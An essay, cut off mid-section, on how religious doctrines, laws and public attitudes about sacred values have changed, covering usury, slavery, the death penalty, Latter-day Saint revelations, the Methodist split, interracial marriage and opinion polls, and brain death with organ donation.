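In *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999), Noonan's former law clerk Cathleen Kaveny considers usury the hardest of these cases to reconcile with official teaching, because popes, three ecumenical councils and all the theologians had taught the ban. A contributor to the 1913 *Catholic Encyclopedia* argued that the pope's 1745 ruling was not infallible because he had addressed it only to the bishops of Italy. Kaveny points out that Catholics who want to relax the ban on contraception now make the same kind of argument. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for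 interest but rejects it for contraception needs a further argument for treating the two differently.

### Hillel's legal fiction

Deuteronomy tells creditors to cancel debts every seventh year, and warns them not to refuse a poor neighbour a loan because that year is near. By the late first century BCE lenders were refusing anyway. According to the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, the sage Hillel responded with the prosbul, a document in which a lender declares to a panel of judges that he will collect his debts whenever he wishes. The rabbis reasoned that this transferred the debts to the court, and that biblical law cancels only what one person owes another. Any lender could therefore use a prosbul to keep his loans from being cancelled, though the commandment stayed in force.

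The Mishnah's explanation makes the prosbul a tragic trade-off, since Hillel gave up the cancellation of debts to save the command to lend to the poor. Some later rabbis disliked the change, and one third-century authority, Samuel, said he would abolish the prosbul if he had the power. The Talmud also records a debate over how a sage could set aside a biblical law at all. Economic pressure lay behind the change, as it did with usury, but Hillel could say he was acting for the people the old rule was meant to protect.

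Legal fictions have also served worse purposes. Canon law forbade priests to shed blood, so from the twelfth century church courts handed condemned heretics to the state, which killed them. Noonan found that canon lawyers accepted this fiction without complaint. The practice was also a revision, because persecuted early Christians had argued that religious coercion was wrong.

### Slavery: a constant principle with new applications

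In 1866, the year after the United States abolished slavery, the Holy Office, the Vatican's department for doctrine, answered questions from a missionary bishop in what is now Ethiopia about whether Christians could take part in contracts over slaves. It ruled that slavery in itself is "by no means repugnant to the natural and divine law" (reprinted in English by the blog Scriptural Mormonism, 2026). Christians could buy and sell slaves who had not been unjustly enslaved, if the sale did not endanger the slaves' lives, morals or faith. They could even buy people who had been unjustly enslaved, provided those people knew they had a right to freedom and freely chose a milder master.

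Twenty-two years later, Leo XIII wrote to the bishops of Brazil in *In Plurimis* that slavery was "wholly opposed" to what God and nature had originally ordained. He presented this as continuous with earlier teaching, claiming that the Church had worked against slavery from the beginning and had avoided sudden emancipation because it would have caused disorder. He cited older sources in support, including St Paul's teaching that in Christ there is neither bond nor free, and a passage in which the sixth-century pope Gregory the Great recommended freeing slaves. Noonan recalls a story in which Gregory saw English slaves on sale in Rome and decided to send missionaries to England, but did not denounce the trade. The historian John McGreevy, writing in Commonweal in 2026, calls Leo's argument a "theological sleight of hand".

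The bishops at the Second Vatican Council called slavery an "infamy" in 1965 and cited no earlier teaching in support. In 1993 John Paul II listed it among intrinsically evil acts, meaning acts that are wrong always and everywhere. Noonan complains that the pope did not try to explain how such a precept against slavery "had been allowed to sleep for centuries".

In *Development or Reversal?*, a First Things review of a later book by Noonan, Cardinal Avery Dulles denied that there had been any reversal. He argued that the principles of Catholic social teaching stay the same, while the rules that apply them change with society. Popes had condemned the enslavement of Canary Islanders in 1435 and of American Indians in 1537, and had repeatedly condemned the slave trade, but they had never condemned slavery as such. Dulles doubted that John Paul II meant to do so either, because slavery is not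 intrinsically evil if any form of servitude was ever justified. This defence of the Church's past is consistent, but it weakens the Church's current teaching on slavery.

In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV called the Church's toleration of slavery a "wound in Christian memory", and a footnote cites the 1866 ruling. He still claimed an underlying continuity, writing that Christians had always affirmed human dignity but took eighteen centuries to recognise fully that slavery was incompatible with it. When John Paul II apologised in 1992, he spoke of baptised people who had failed to live out their faith. But Leo's language implicates the Church itself and his own predecessors, as the theologian Anna Rowlands notes in the National Catholic Reporter.

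Reasoning within the Church shaped how popes justified changing their doctrine on slavery, but it does not explain when they changed it. Governments abolished slavery one after another over about a century, and Noonan observes that "the moralists then responded". McGreevy writes that reform-minded Catholics helped to abolish slavery in Mexico and Haiti, while the Catholics most loyal to Rome rarely became abolitionists.

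### The death penalty in the Catechism

The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, used to allow execution when it was the only practical way to defend people's lives. In 2018 Pope Francis replaced this passage with one that calls the death penalty "inadmissible" (Holy See Press Office, 2018). The new text gives three reasons: people now see more clearly that criminals keep their dignity, the understanding of punishment has changed, and modern prisons can protect the public.

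In its *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, successor to the Holy Office, insisted that the revision did not contradict earlier teaching. It argued that past authorities had the same duty to protect the common good but lacked secure prisons. That explanation works for the third reason, but less well for the claim that execution is an attack on the dignity of the person, because a murderer in 1500 had as much dignity as one today. Kaveny had noticed the difficulty in 1999, when John Paul II was already moving in this direction. Better prisons do not refute the view, once held by Catholic thinkers, that executing the guilty was a positive good that restored justice and treated criminals as responsible for their acts.

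Outsiders also led the change on capital punishment. Noonan names Cesare Beccaria, an anticlerical eighteenth-century Italian, as its first effective critic. Most of western Europe had stopped executing people before the Church changed its Catechism in 2018, so the Church was under little pressure from governments there and had more to explain to its own members.

### Newman's tests

John Henry Newman, an Anglican theologian who became a Catholic in 1845 and later a cardinal, tried to say how one could tell a true development of doctrine from a corruption. His chapter *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* sets out seven "notes" of a true one:

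1. Preservation of type: the doctrine remains the same kind of thing.
2. Continuity of principles: the ideas behind it do not change.
3. Power of assimilation: it can absorb outside ideas without losing its identity.
4. Logical sequence: later stages follow from earlier ones.
5. Anticipation of its future: early hints of the later form exist.
6. Conservative action upon its past: the new form protects what came before.
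7. Chronic vigour: it stays alive over a long time.

In a passage that The Catholic Thing (2012) reprints, Newman wrote that these notes vary in force and applicability, and he did not offer them as a method of proof.

Whether the condemnation of slavery continues or overturns earlier Catholic doctrine depends on how one describes that doctrine. If the principle is that every person bears the image of God, the condemnation continues it and drops a mistaken belief about what slavery does to people. Kaveny analyses the case this way. But if the principle is that one person can hold a just title to another's labour for life, as the Holy Office taught in 1866, the condemnation overturns it. In 1863 Newman declined to call slavery intrinsically evil, reasoning that if it were, St Paul would have had to order the slaveholder Philemon to free his slaves at once.

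Some Catholics therefore think that "development" is a euphemism for reversal. The theologian Daniel Finn writes that the Church reversed its teaching on usury and slavery. Catholic Bridge's online text of *Christian Moral Principles* accepts that contradicting an earlier teaching does not develop it, but classes slavery as something the Church had condoned "without a firm judgment". That is hard to maintain, because the Holy Office had set out the conditions for a valid sale of slaves. A critic in Crisis Magazine's *Development of Doctrine and Its Discontents* complains instead that Newman played down logical constraints and left it to the Church's authority to recognise which developments are genuine. If so, Newman's notes can reassure people who already trust that authority, but they give others little reason to believe that a given change was for the better.

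### New revelation among the Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints believes that its president receives revelation from God, so it can openly replace a commandment. Its members began practising plural marriage in the early 1840s, following a revelation to their founder, Joseph Smith. Congress outlawed the practice, and the Supreme Court upheld the laws. In September 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced in the Manifesto (*Official Declaration 1*) that he would obey the law, and he advised members to do the same.

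Woodruff explained his reasons in 1891. He said God had shown him that if plural marriage continued, the government would confiscate the temples and imprison the leaders, and the ceremonies for the living and the dead would stop. He asked members which course was wisest. He was weighing plural marriage against temple ceremonies, which Latter-day Saints believe help to save the dead. Because both were sacred, the choice differed from the trade-offs that offended people in Tetlock's experiments, although it sounds similar. Woodruff also said that he would have let every temple be taken and gone to prison if God had not commanded otherwise.

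Outside pressure was clearly decisive, and Woodruff said that persecution would have ended the practice anyway. The revelation let his followers give it up in obedience to God rather than to Congress. The federal government threatened something its opponents valued even more, rather than offering them money as in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues. Its success is evidence that coercion can end a sacred practice, but not that persuasion can.

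The ban on Black men in the priesthood ended differently. In 1852 Brigham Young, Smith's successor, announced that men of Black African descent could not hold the priesthood, an office open to nearly all other male members. The ban also kept Black men and women from the most important temple ceremonies. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) acknowledges that no documented revelation lay behind the ban. Later presidents nevertheless kept it, "in spite of increasing social pressure", because they felt they needed a revelation to end it. *Race, the Priesthood, and Temples*, by the historian Paul Reeve, shows that Smith left no known statement of a racial ban and that at least two Black men became priesthood holders in his time. Later presidents could have drawn on this precedent, but the ban stayed in place for more than a century.

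President Spencer Kimball announced the revelation that ended the ban in June 1978. Protests against the church's policy had peaked around 1970 and had faded by then. The church's account emphasises Kimball's prayers and his experience of Black believers, including members who supported the building of a temple in São Paulo and people in West Africa who asked for missionaries. The temple also created a practical problem, because many Brazilians have mixed ancestry and leaders could not easily decide whom to exclude. Contact with Black believers, the church's practical needs and the earlier protests probably all contributed, but the church's own account is not a reliable basis for separating their effects.

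Belief in continuing revelation made it easier for Latter-day Saint leaders to admit error. Soon after the church ended its ban on ordaining Black men in 1978, the apostle Bruce McConkie told members to forget whatever he or Brigham Young had said against the new policy, because they had spoken "with a limited understanding". Catholic officials have rarely been able to speak so plainly about their predecessors. But the same belief had helped keep the ban in place, because leaders waited for a divine command rather than dropping it as a human policy.

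### Whether believers follow

Some believers do not follow when doctrine changes. Some Latter-day Saint leaders kept secretly performing plural marriages until a second manifesto in 1904, and breakaway groups still practise polygamy. No such split followed the 1978 revelation, perhaps because it asked most members to give up so little. A 2021 Pew Research Center survey found that most American Catholics still favoured the death penalty, three years after the Catechism ruled it out.

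Researchers have studied Pope Francis's influence more closely on climate change, which he presented as a moral issue in a 2015 encyclical. Schuldt and colleagues, in *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (2017), showed some Americans a photograph of the pope before asking for their views, and these people were more likely to see climate change as a moral matter. Li and colleagues, in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), used surveys taken before and after the encyclical and found no overall link between having heard of it and concern about the climate. Liberals who knew of it were more concerned, conservatives who knew of it were less so, and conservative Catholics tended to discount the pope's credibility on the subject. These surveys cannot prove that the encyclical caused the divide. Climate change was also a new subject for papal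 teaching rather than a reversal, so neither study shows how believers react when a leader withdraws something they hold sacred. Still, followers seem to judge a leader by the values they already hold, as well as being influenced by the leader's values.

### The Methodist split

The United Methodist Church, a Protestant denomination with most of its members in the United States and Africa, sets its rules by vote at an elected General Conference. In 1972 the conference declared homosexual practice "incompatible with Christian teaching". In 2019, after decades of dispute, delegates voted 438 to 384 to keep and tighten the bans on same-sex weddings and on clergy in same-sex relationships. Many American leaders refused to enforce them.

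The conference also let American congregations leave with their property if two thirds of voting members agreed and the congregation paid what it owed. By the end of 2023 more than 7,600 had left, about a quarter of the total in the United States. Most were conservative, and many joined the new Global Methodist Church. In 2024 the remaining delegates repealed the ban on gay clergy by 692 to 51 and removed the 1972 declaration. Within weeks the church in Côte d'Ivoire, which has more than a million members, voted to leave.

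The traditionalists had won the vote in 2019, so most of the American departures came before the doctrine changed. The lopsided result in 2024 is poor evidence that Methodists persuaded one another, because many of the people who held the old rule sacred had already left. Some who stayed accepted a compromise that keeps the denomination together by letting each region of the world make its own rules on such matters. Regional conferences ratified that plan in 2025.

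### Who may revise a sacred value

Catholic law and Latter-day Saint belief give the authority to revise doctrine to a particular office. When Woodruff presented the Manifesto, his colleague Lorenzo Snow asked members to accept it because Woodruff alone had the authority to issue it. But the people who first see an error seldom hold that office. Noonan finds that the earliest effective critics of Catholic teaching on slavery, heresy and the death penalty were mostly outside the Church and spoke for people its theologians had not heard. The theologians had worked on the same questions for so long that they shared the same blind spots.

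Insiders who argue for a change early can be punished for it. Until the 1960s the Catholic Church taught that a Catholic ruler should suppress heresy by force where possible. The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued against this in 1948, and his superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject. At the Second Vatican Council the bishops adopted a declaration on religious freedom by 2,308 votes to 70. Murray had learned from American experience, but he could show bishops how to accept religious freedom as Catholics. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre replied that the new teaching could be true only if the old one was false, and he eventually went into schism.

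Kaveny compares theologians to lawyers, who try to present even a bold argument as an application of settled law. Arguing this way shows loyalty to the tradition and keeps others' trust in it. She also gives the opposing view, that an authority loses more trust by appearing unable to learn than by admitting a mistake. Leo XIV's apology tests that view. McGreevy explains that the apology makes some Catholics nervous because, if doctrine on slavery could develop, other settled matters might too. Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* reports that Leo has questioned whether the Church's traditional just war theory still holds. But in December 2025 a Vatican commission advised against ordaining women as deacons, though it did not treat the matter as finally closed.

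An AI system that argues with a believer is in Beccaria's position rather than Murray's. It can find precedents in the believer's own tradition faster than most theologians, but it holds no office and has nothing to lose if the community splits. If it spoke as a fellow believer, it would claim a standing it does not have, and the believer could reasonably call that trickery.

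## Interracial marriage: a court ruling ahead of public opinion

In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage, when only about one American in five approved of such marriages. The ruling required officials to stop enforcing the bans, but unlike a pope's revision of doctrine, it did not ask people to change their beliefs. Today nearly all Americans approve. Because pollsters have asked about the subject since 1958, this case is a better test than abolition or church doctrine of whether opinion shifted because people changed their minds or because younger generations replaced older ones.

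### From Perez to Loving

In 1947 Andrea Perez and Sylvester Davis applied for a marriage licence in Los Angeles, and the county clerk refused because she was white and he was Black. California had banned such marriages since 1850, and later extended the ban to "Mongolians" and Malays. The couple, both Catholics, argued that their church had no rule against their marriage, so the state was keeping them from a sacrament.

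In *Perez v. Sharp* (1948), the California Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage by four votes to three. American law still allowed segregation if the separate facilities were equal, but Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that this could not apply to marriage, because one train seat can replace another, while the right to marry is a right to marry "the person of one's choice". He also found that the ban failed to keep the races apart as intended, since white people could still marry Indians and Mexicans, and people of mixed ancestry could marry one another.

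1947project's *champ crow hunter boasts kill of 1423* (2005), a local history post, quotes Justice John Shenk's dissent. He could not see how laws that had been valid for so long had become unconstitutional "with no change in the factual situation". Traynor answered, in part, that scientists no longer believed the old claims the clerk had relied on, which held that mixed marriages produced sickly children.

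Mildred Jeter, who was Black, and Richard Loving, who was white, married in Washington, D.C., in June 1958 and went home to Virginia, where their marriage was a felony. They pleaded guilty. The judge suspended a one-year jail sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. In 1963 Mildred Loving wrote to the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, and her letter reached a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Milestone Documents' *Loving v. Virginia*. The lawyer took the case back to the trial judge, Leon Bazile, who upheld the conviction in January 1965. Bazile wrote that God had placed the races on separate continents, which showed "that he did not intend for the races to mix".

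Virginia's law had some marks of a protected value. It defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatever" of other blood, so any amount counted as much as a large one. But it made an exception for people with one-sixteenth or less American Indian ancestry, because Virginians wanted to honour the descendants of Pocahontas as white. The law also didn't carry out Bazile's theology, since it stopped white people from marrying anyone who wasn't white but let all the other races marry one another.

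In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), Virginia argued that its ban on interracial marriage treated the races equally because it punished both partners alike. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence. It concluded that the law existed to maintain white supremacy, because it banned only interracial marriages that involved white people.

The ruling made the bans in 16 states unenforceable. Elected legislators in another 14 states had repealed theirs in the previous 15 years, when hardly any Americans told pollsters that they approved of interracial marriage. Nearly half of the bans that existed in the early 1950s were therefore gone before the Court acted. Legislators and the public can want to stop punishing a marriage without approving of it.

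### How opinion followed

According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 20% did in 1968, the year after *Loving*. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more people disapproved than approved until 1983. Approval first reached a majority in 1997, at 64%, up from 48% in the previous reading. The latest reading, from 2021, is 94%.

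The Court was 30 years ahead of majority opinion, though mainly ahead of white opinion. In 1968, 56% of non-white Americans already approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white Americans.

The polls show no sign that the ruling made approval rise faster. Approval rose by about 1.6 points a year between 1958 and 1968, and about 1.5 from then until 1997. This comparison is crude, because the first period includes both the civil rights movement and the first year after *Loving*, and nobody knows how opinion would have moved without the ruling. In 1991 approval was 33% in the South, where most of the last bans had been, and 50% to 60% in other regions. The gap had almost closed by 2021. The end of the bans may have helped the South catch up, but southern approval also had more room to rise.

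### Alabama's dead ban

Alabama's constitution of 1901 barred the legislature from ever legalising marriage between a white person and a Black person. In 1970, after *Loving*, a judge near Fort McClellan still refused a licence to a white soldier and his Black fiancée. A court struck down the state's marriage law only after the federal government sued (The Nation's *Marital Color Line*). The constitutional clause remained, without legal force, until voters removed it in a referendum in November 2000.

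Before the vote, a University of South Alabama poll found that only 31% of white respondents approved of interracial marriage, yet nearly two thirds of all respondents wanted to remove the clause. Pew Charitable Trusts' *alabama voters to decide fate of miscegenation ban* (2000) describes this as being "of two minds". Even if all Black Alabamians, about a quarter of the state's population, favoured removal, roughly half of white Alabamians must have favoured it too, including many who disapproved of interracial marriage.

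Alabama voted to remove the clause by 801,725 votes to 545,933, or 59% to 41%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama Interracial Marriage, Amendment 2 (2000)*. Support for removal was somewhat lower than in the poll. Voters may have differed from those polled, and some of those polled may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

Keeping the clause could not have prevented any marriages. Some opponents of repeal may have had other reasons, but the words themselves probably mattered to many of them, much as symbolic concessions mattered to the Israelis and Palestinians whom Ginges and colleagues questioned. Few politicians had wanted to raise the subject, but the Republican attorney general, Bill Pryor, called for repeal in his 1999 inaugural address and campaigned for it.

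### Separating replacement from changed minds

Approval can rise because people change their minds, because younger cohorts replace older ones, or both. According to *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, cohort replacement changes overall attitudes only if the share of people born after a certain date grows and those people differ persistently from the people born before it.

Suppose a survey divides the public by birth year into an older and a younger group, and repeats the question some decades later:

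| Group | Share of public, first survey | Approval, first survey | Share of public, second survey | Approval, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Younger | 40% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 32% | 100% | 51% |

The totals are averages weighted by each group's share. At first, 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32, and later 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 51, a rise of 19 points.

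The effect of replacement is how much total approval would change if approval within each group stayed fixed and only the groups' shares of the public changed. The younger group's share grows by 30 percentage points, and its approval is 30 points higher than the older group's, so replacement adds 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. If the shares stayed fixed instead, the 10-point rise in approval within both groups would raise the total by 10 points, which is the effect of changed minds.

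The numbers here add up neatly because the gap between the groups stays at 30 points. When the gap changes, the answer depends on whether one uses the first or second survey's figures, and analysts often average the two.

The groups have to be birth cohorts, not age brackets, because people move from one bracket to the next. Even then, a change within a cohort could come from events that affect everyone or from growing older. Birth year and survey year together determine age, so no survey can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to add an assumption, for example that ageing has little effect on the attitude.

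### Who changed their minds about race

Gallup's results by age show that many people changed their minds. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when 64% of people under 30 approved of interracial marriage, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those aged 50 and over. If nobody had changed their mind after that, approval among people aged 50 and over in 2021 could hardly have been higher than 64%, but Gallup found 91%. Immigration and earlier deaths among people who disapproved might explain part of this gap of at least 27 points, but probably not much.

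These figures are less informative about people who were already over 50 in 1991, the group most opposed to such marriages. Most of them had died by 2021, and some probably never came to approve.

Statistical studies of racial attitudes also find both that people changed their minds and that younger cohorts replaced older ones. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analysed 283 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, between 1972 and 2018. Objection to a close relative marrying a Black partner was among the 15 that changed most. Hout measured how much knowing a respondent's birth cohort improves a prediction based on the survey year, and how much knowing the year improves a prediction based on cohort. The partial correlations were 0.23 for differences between cohorts and 0.16 for changes within them. These indicate that replacement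 mattered somewhat more, though they are not shares of the total change.

After Hout adjusted for education, ethnicity, region and other traits, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.15. The adjustment reduced the measured change in racial attitudes, which suggests that growth in the Hispanic and Asian populations caused some of that change.

Morgan (2022), in *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities*, used the same survey to study white adults. He estimated how replacement changed their attitudes between 2006 and 2012, projected that trend forward, and attributed any further change to people changing their minds. Prejudice fell by 0.225 standard deviations between 2012 and 2018, or by 0.178 after he removed the projected effect of replacement. By this estimate, replacement accounts for about a fifth of the fall. The estimates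 are rough, with standard errors of about 0.06.

The balance between cohort replacement and change within cohorts probably varies by period. *Young white adults* found that attitudes on 12 questions about racial policy seldom shifted significantly within cohorts between 1984 and 1990. But Downey, in *You Would Choose Now*, followed several racial attitudes over a longer period and found steady declines in prejudice even after controlling for the mix of cohorts. None of this evidence covers the years just before and after *Loving*, because the General Social Survey began in 1972.

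How opinions change may also depend on the subject. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* finds that views on awkward subjects change less within people's lifetimes. If so, talking may be one way people revise their views, and sacred values are often hard to talk about.

People can also approve of interracial marriage in general but oppose it in their own family. Morgan found that 16.5% of white adults surveyed between 2014 and 2018 would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person, although Gallup had found 87% general approval among all adults in 2013. Both surveys may underestimate opposition, since people tend to understate their prejudice to interviewers.

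### Can courts cause social change?

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts can rarely produce significant social change by themselves, because judges are bound by precedent, politicians appoint them, and they rely on other people to carry out their orders. His main example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. The figure rose steeply after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated districts. Rosenberg also found little evidence that *Brown* had changed white opinion or inspired the civil rights movement.

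*Loving* fits this account in part. The justices were joining a trend, since 14 legislatures had already repealed their bans. But the other 16 states still had theirs, so the ruling mattered a great deal to couples there. Alabama's voters took another 33 years to remove their state's unenforceable clause. The ruling was also easier to carry out than *Brown*, because county clerks had only to issue licences, while school districts had to reorganise.

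Some of Rosenberg's critics reply that he looked for the wrong kind of effect. The political scientist Michael McCann, who studied campaigns for equal pay, found that lawsuits helped activists recruit members and put pressure on employers even when they won little in court. *Loving* may also have worked indirectly, by allowing couples to live openly among relatives and neighbours who would get to know them. The legal historian Michael Klarman thinks that *Brown* mattered mainly through the backlash it provoked. In his account, it hardened white resistance in the South, and the resulting violence against protesters turned northern opinion towards civil rights. If he is right, a ruling can contribute to moral change through a backlash that no judge planned and nobody would recommend provoking.

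These are good reasons not to dismiss the influence of courts, but they do not show that *Loving* changed many minds. Approval rose slowly and steadily, which fits Rosenberg's view at least as well. Researchers have better data for testing whether same-sex marriage rulings changed attitudes to gay people.

### The contrast with *Roe v. Wade*

Court rulings do not reliably lead the public to agree with them. In 1973, six years after *Loving*, the Supreme Court struck down most state bans on abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, but Americans did not converge on abortion as they had on interracial marriage. In Hout's ranking of 283 questions by how much the answers changed, abortion came 237th.

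In *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, Rainey and Jackson (2026) examined surveys from 1972 to 2022 that asked whether abortion should be legal in six situations, such as rape or poverty. Support fell in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s, fell again around the turn of the century and then slowly rose. Generations differed by at most 0.3 of the six situations, and baby boomers supported abortion rights more than younger generations did. The replacement of older generations by younger ones could therefore hardly change overall support for abortion rights, whereas it made opinion on interracial marriage more tolerant as older opponents died.

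Support for abortion rights was highest in 2022, when the Court overturned *Roe*. Only 17% of that year's interviews took place before the decision, and the press had published a leaked draft of it weeks earlier. Rainey and Jackson think the draft and the ruling probably moved opinion, which would mean that the public moved away from the Court's position.

The two cases may differ partly because of what the opponents believed. Opponents of interracial marriage predicted harms that people could check, such as sickly children, and the growing number of ordinary families was evidence against those predictions. Many opponents of abortion believe that each abortion kills a person, which experience with legal abortion can't refute. Many people on the other side hold a woman's control over her own body just as sacred, so that dispute is between two sacred values.

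### Permission and belief

*Loving* required officials to stop punishing interracial couples and to recognise their marriages, but it did not require anyone to approve. Judge Bazile could go on believing that God wanted the races apart, and a white Alabamian could vote against the ban in 2000 while hoping that his own daughter would marry a white man. People who held racial separation sacred lost the state's endorsement, but many kept their view for decades or for the rest of their lives.

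*Loving* is a strong precedent for removing a prohibition before the public is ready, but a weak one for using a chatbot to press people into approving. A couple's right to marry can justify lifting a ban whatever their neighbours think. It does not entitle anyone to change the neighbours' minds by whatever method works, because an attempt to change people's beliefs has to be judged by how it influences them.

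## Organ donation and brain death: the body as a gift

After *Loving*, interracial couples could marry whatever their neighbours thought, but transplant surgeons could take organs from the dead only if donors or relatives agreed. The surgeons were asking people to accept something that many had always regarded as desecration. Most Americans now accept it. In the *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025), commissioned by HRSA, a US government health agency, 93% of respondents supported organ donation, about the same share as in 1993.

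### The whole body and the beating heart

From 1752 to 1832, English judges could order surgeons to dissect hanged murderers as a further punishment. Many Christians expected their bodies to rise again. Jewish law forbids mutilating a corpse, profiting from it or delaying its burial, and Muslims cite a saying of Muhammad that breaking a dead person's bone is like breaking a living person's.

Some of this feeling survives. HRSA asked Americans whether a body should be buried with all its parts, and their answers were among the strongest predictors of whether they supported donation. People are also more uneasy about donating visible parts. While 64% would donate their hands after death, only 46% would donate their face.

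The second obstacle was the belief that death comes when the heart stops. For most of history this caused little difficulty, because the heart, lungs and brain failed within minutes of one another. In the 1950s, mechanical respirators began to keep the heart beating in patients whose brains had stopped working. In December 1967, the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant. Hearts deteriorate quickly without blood, so surgeons wanted donors whose blood was still circulating. The bioethicist Robert Truog explains in a Harvard Gazette interview (2018) that people asked whether these donors were already dead or whether taking the heart killed them.

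### A pope leaves the question to doctors

Ten years earlier, Bruno Haid, an anaesthetist in Innsbruck, had asked the pope about unconscious patients on respirators. Pius XII (1957) answered in *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica* that doctors need not use a respirator in a hopeless case. People have a duty to preserve life only by ordinary means, which he defined as those that impose no extraordinary burden on themselves or others. Doctors could therefore turn off the machine before the patient's circulation stopped, and Pius did not consider this euthanasia.

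Haid also asked when such a patient was dead. Pius kept the traditional view that death is the separation of soul and body, but he left it to doctors to define the moment of death. No religious or moral principle could settle that fact in a particular case, so it lay outside the Church's competence. But he added that human life probably continues as long as its vital functions do, even with artificial help, and that doctors who could not resolve a doubt should generally presume the patient was alive.

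### The Harvard committee

In August 1968, eight months after Barnard's operation, a Harvard Medical School committee published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*. Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist, chaired the committee. Its 13 members included a lawyer, a theologian and a historian, but most were doctors. Two of the doctors, Joseph Murray and John Merrill, had taken part in the first successful kidney transplant in 1954.

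The committee proposed that doctors declare a patient dead if the patient met three conditions:

1. The patient does not respond to anything, even intense pain.
2. The patient does not move or breathe unaided, including during three minutes with the respirator off.
3. The patient has no reflexes, so that, for example, the pupils stay wide in bright light.

A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

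The committee gave two reasons for the change: the burden that permanently unconscious patients placed on themselves, their families, hospitals and people who needed their beds, and the controversy that "obsolete criteria" for death could cause in obtaining organs. These are reasons for wanting to be able to call such patients dead, but they aren't evidence that the patients are dead. The Harvard Crimson reported that philosophers and theologians soon attacked the committee's approach.

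To limit conflicts of interest, the committee recommended that doctors involved in a later transplant take no part in declaring the donor dead. But it also wanted doctors to declare death before turning off the respirator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone still legally alive. The courts were an obstacle. In 1958 the Arkansas Supreme Court had dismissed a claim that a woman who spent 17 days in a coma had died at the moment of her car crash, holding that someone who is breathing, "though unconscious, is not dead".

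Harvard Medical School's committee supported its proposal by quoting Pius XII's remark about the Church's competence, but it left out his presumption in favour of life and his view that life probably continues while a machine sustains the vital functions. He had left it to doctors to define death without endorsing the definition they later chose.

### Brain death and the main objection to it

Brain death is the permanent loss of all functions of the whole brain, including the brainstem, which controls breathing. It differs from a vegetative state, in which the brainstem still works and the patient breathes, wakes and sleeps without showing awareness.

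The main philosophical objection to the brain death criterion is that a body can go on living without a working brain. In 1981 a US presidential commission defended the new criterion by arguing that the brain integrates the body's parts into a single organism, so that a body without a working brain is only a collection of organs. The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this in 1998 with about 175 cases in which the heart had kept beating for at least a week after brain death, including one boy whose heart had beaten for more than 14 years. With a ventilator and nursing care, such bodies still seem to function as organisms. They digest food, heal wounds and fight infections, and some pregnant women's bodies have sustained a fetus until doctors could deliver it.

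A defender could reply that a person dies when consciousness is gone for good, whatever the body does. Truog told the Harvard Gazette that this idea is not entirely intuitive. Patients in a permanent vegetative state would also count as dead under this definition, but hardly anyone would bury a person who is breathing.

*Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008), by the President's Council on Bioethics, offered another defence of brain death. Most council members accepted that Shewmon's cases had undermined the argument from integration. They argued instead that an organism has to act on its surroundings to get what it needs, and that a patient who will never be conscious and has no drive to breathe can no longer do this. This argument supports the line the law already drew between life and death, although a body that absorbs food and fights infection still seems to do some of what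 an organism does.

Truog and some other critics would still take organs from these patients because they think consent and the permanent loss of consciousness justify it, even if the patient is biologically alive. But surgeons would then have to admit that they sometimes end a life to save others, which many people would find intolerable. The brain-death definition let doctors keep the rule against killing a patient for organs while changing which patients the rule covered. Theologians had treated the ban on usury in much the same way.

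### Two model laws

American states make their own laws on organ donation, and a national body of lawyers drafts model acts for them to adopt. In July 1968, a few days before the Harvard committee published its report, this body approved the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. The act let adults donate their organs by signing a card in front of two witnesses. If someone had left no instructions, relatives could make the gift. A donor's decision legally bound the family, but hospitals usually kept asking relatives. Every state adopted a version of the act within about five years.

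The act did not define death. The Harvard committee had thought new laws unnecessary unless doctors disagreed or a great controversy arose, but Kansas passed a law defining death in 1970, and other states followed with different wording. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981 offered a common standard. Under it, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Most states adopted it or something close to it. New Jersey later let people with religious objections insist on the older standard, based on circulation and breathing.

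### How a violation became a gift

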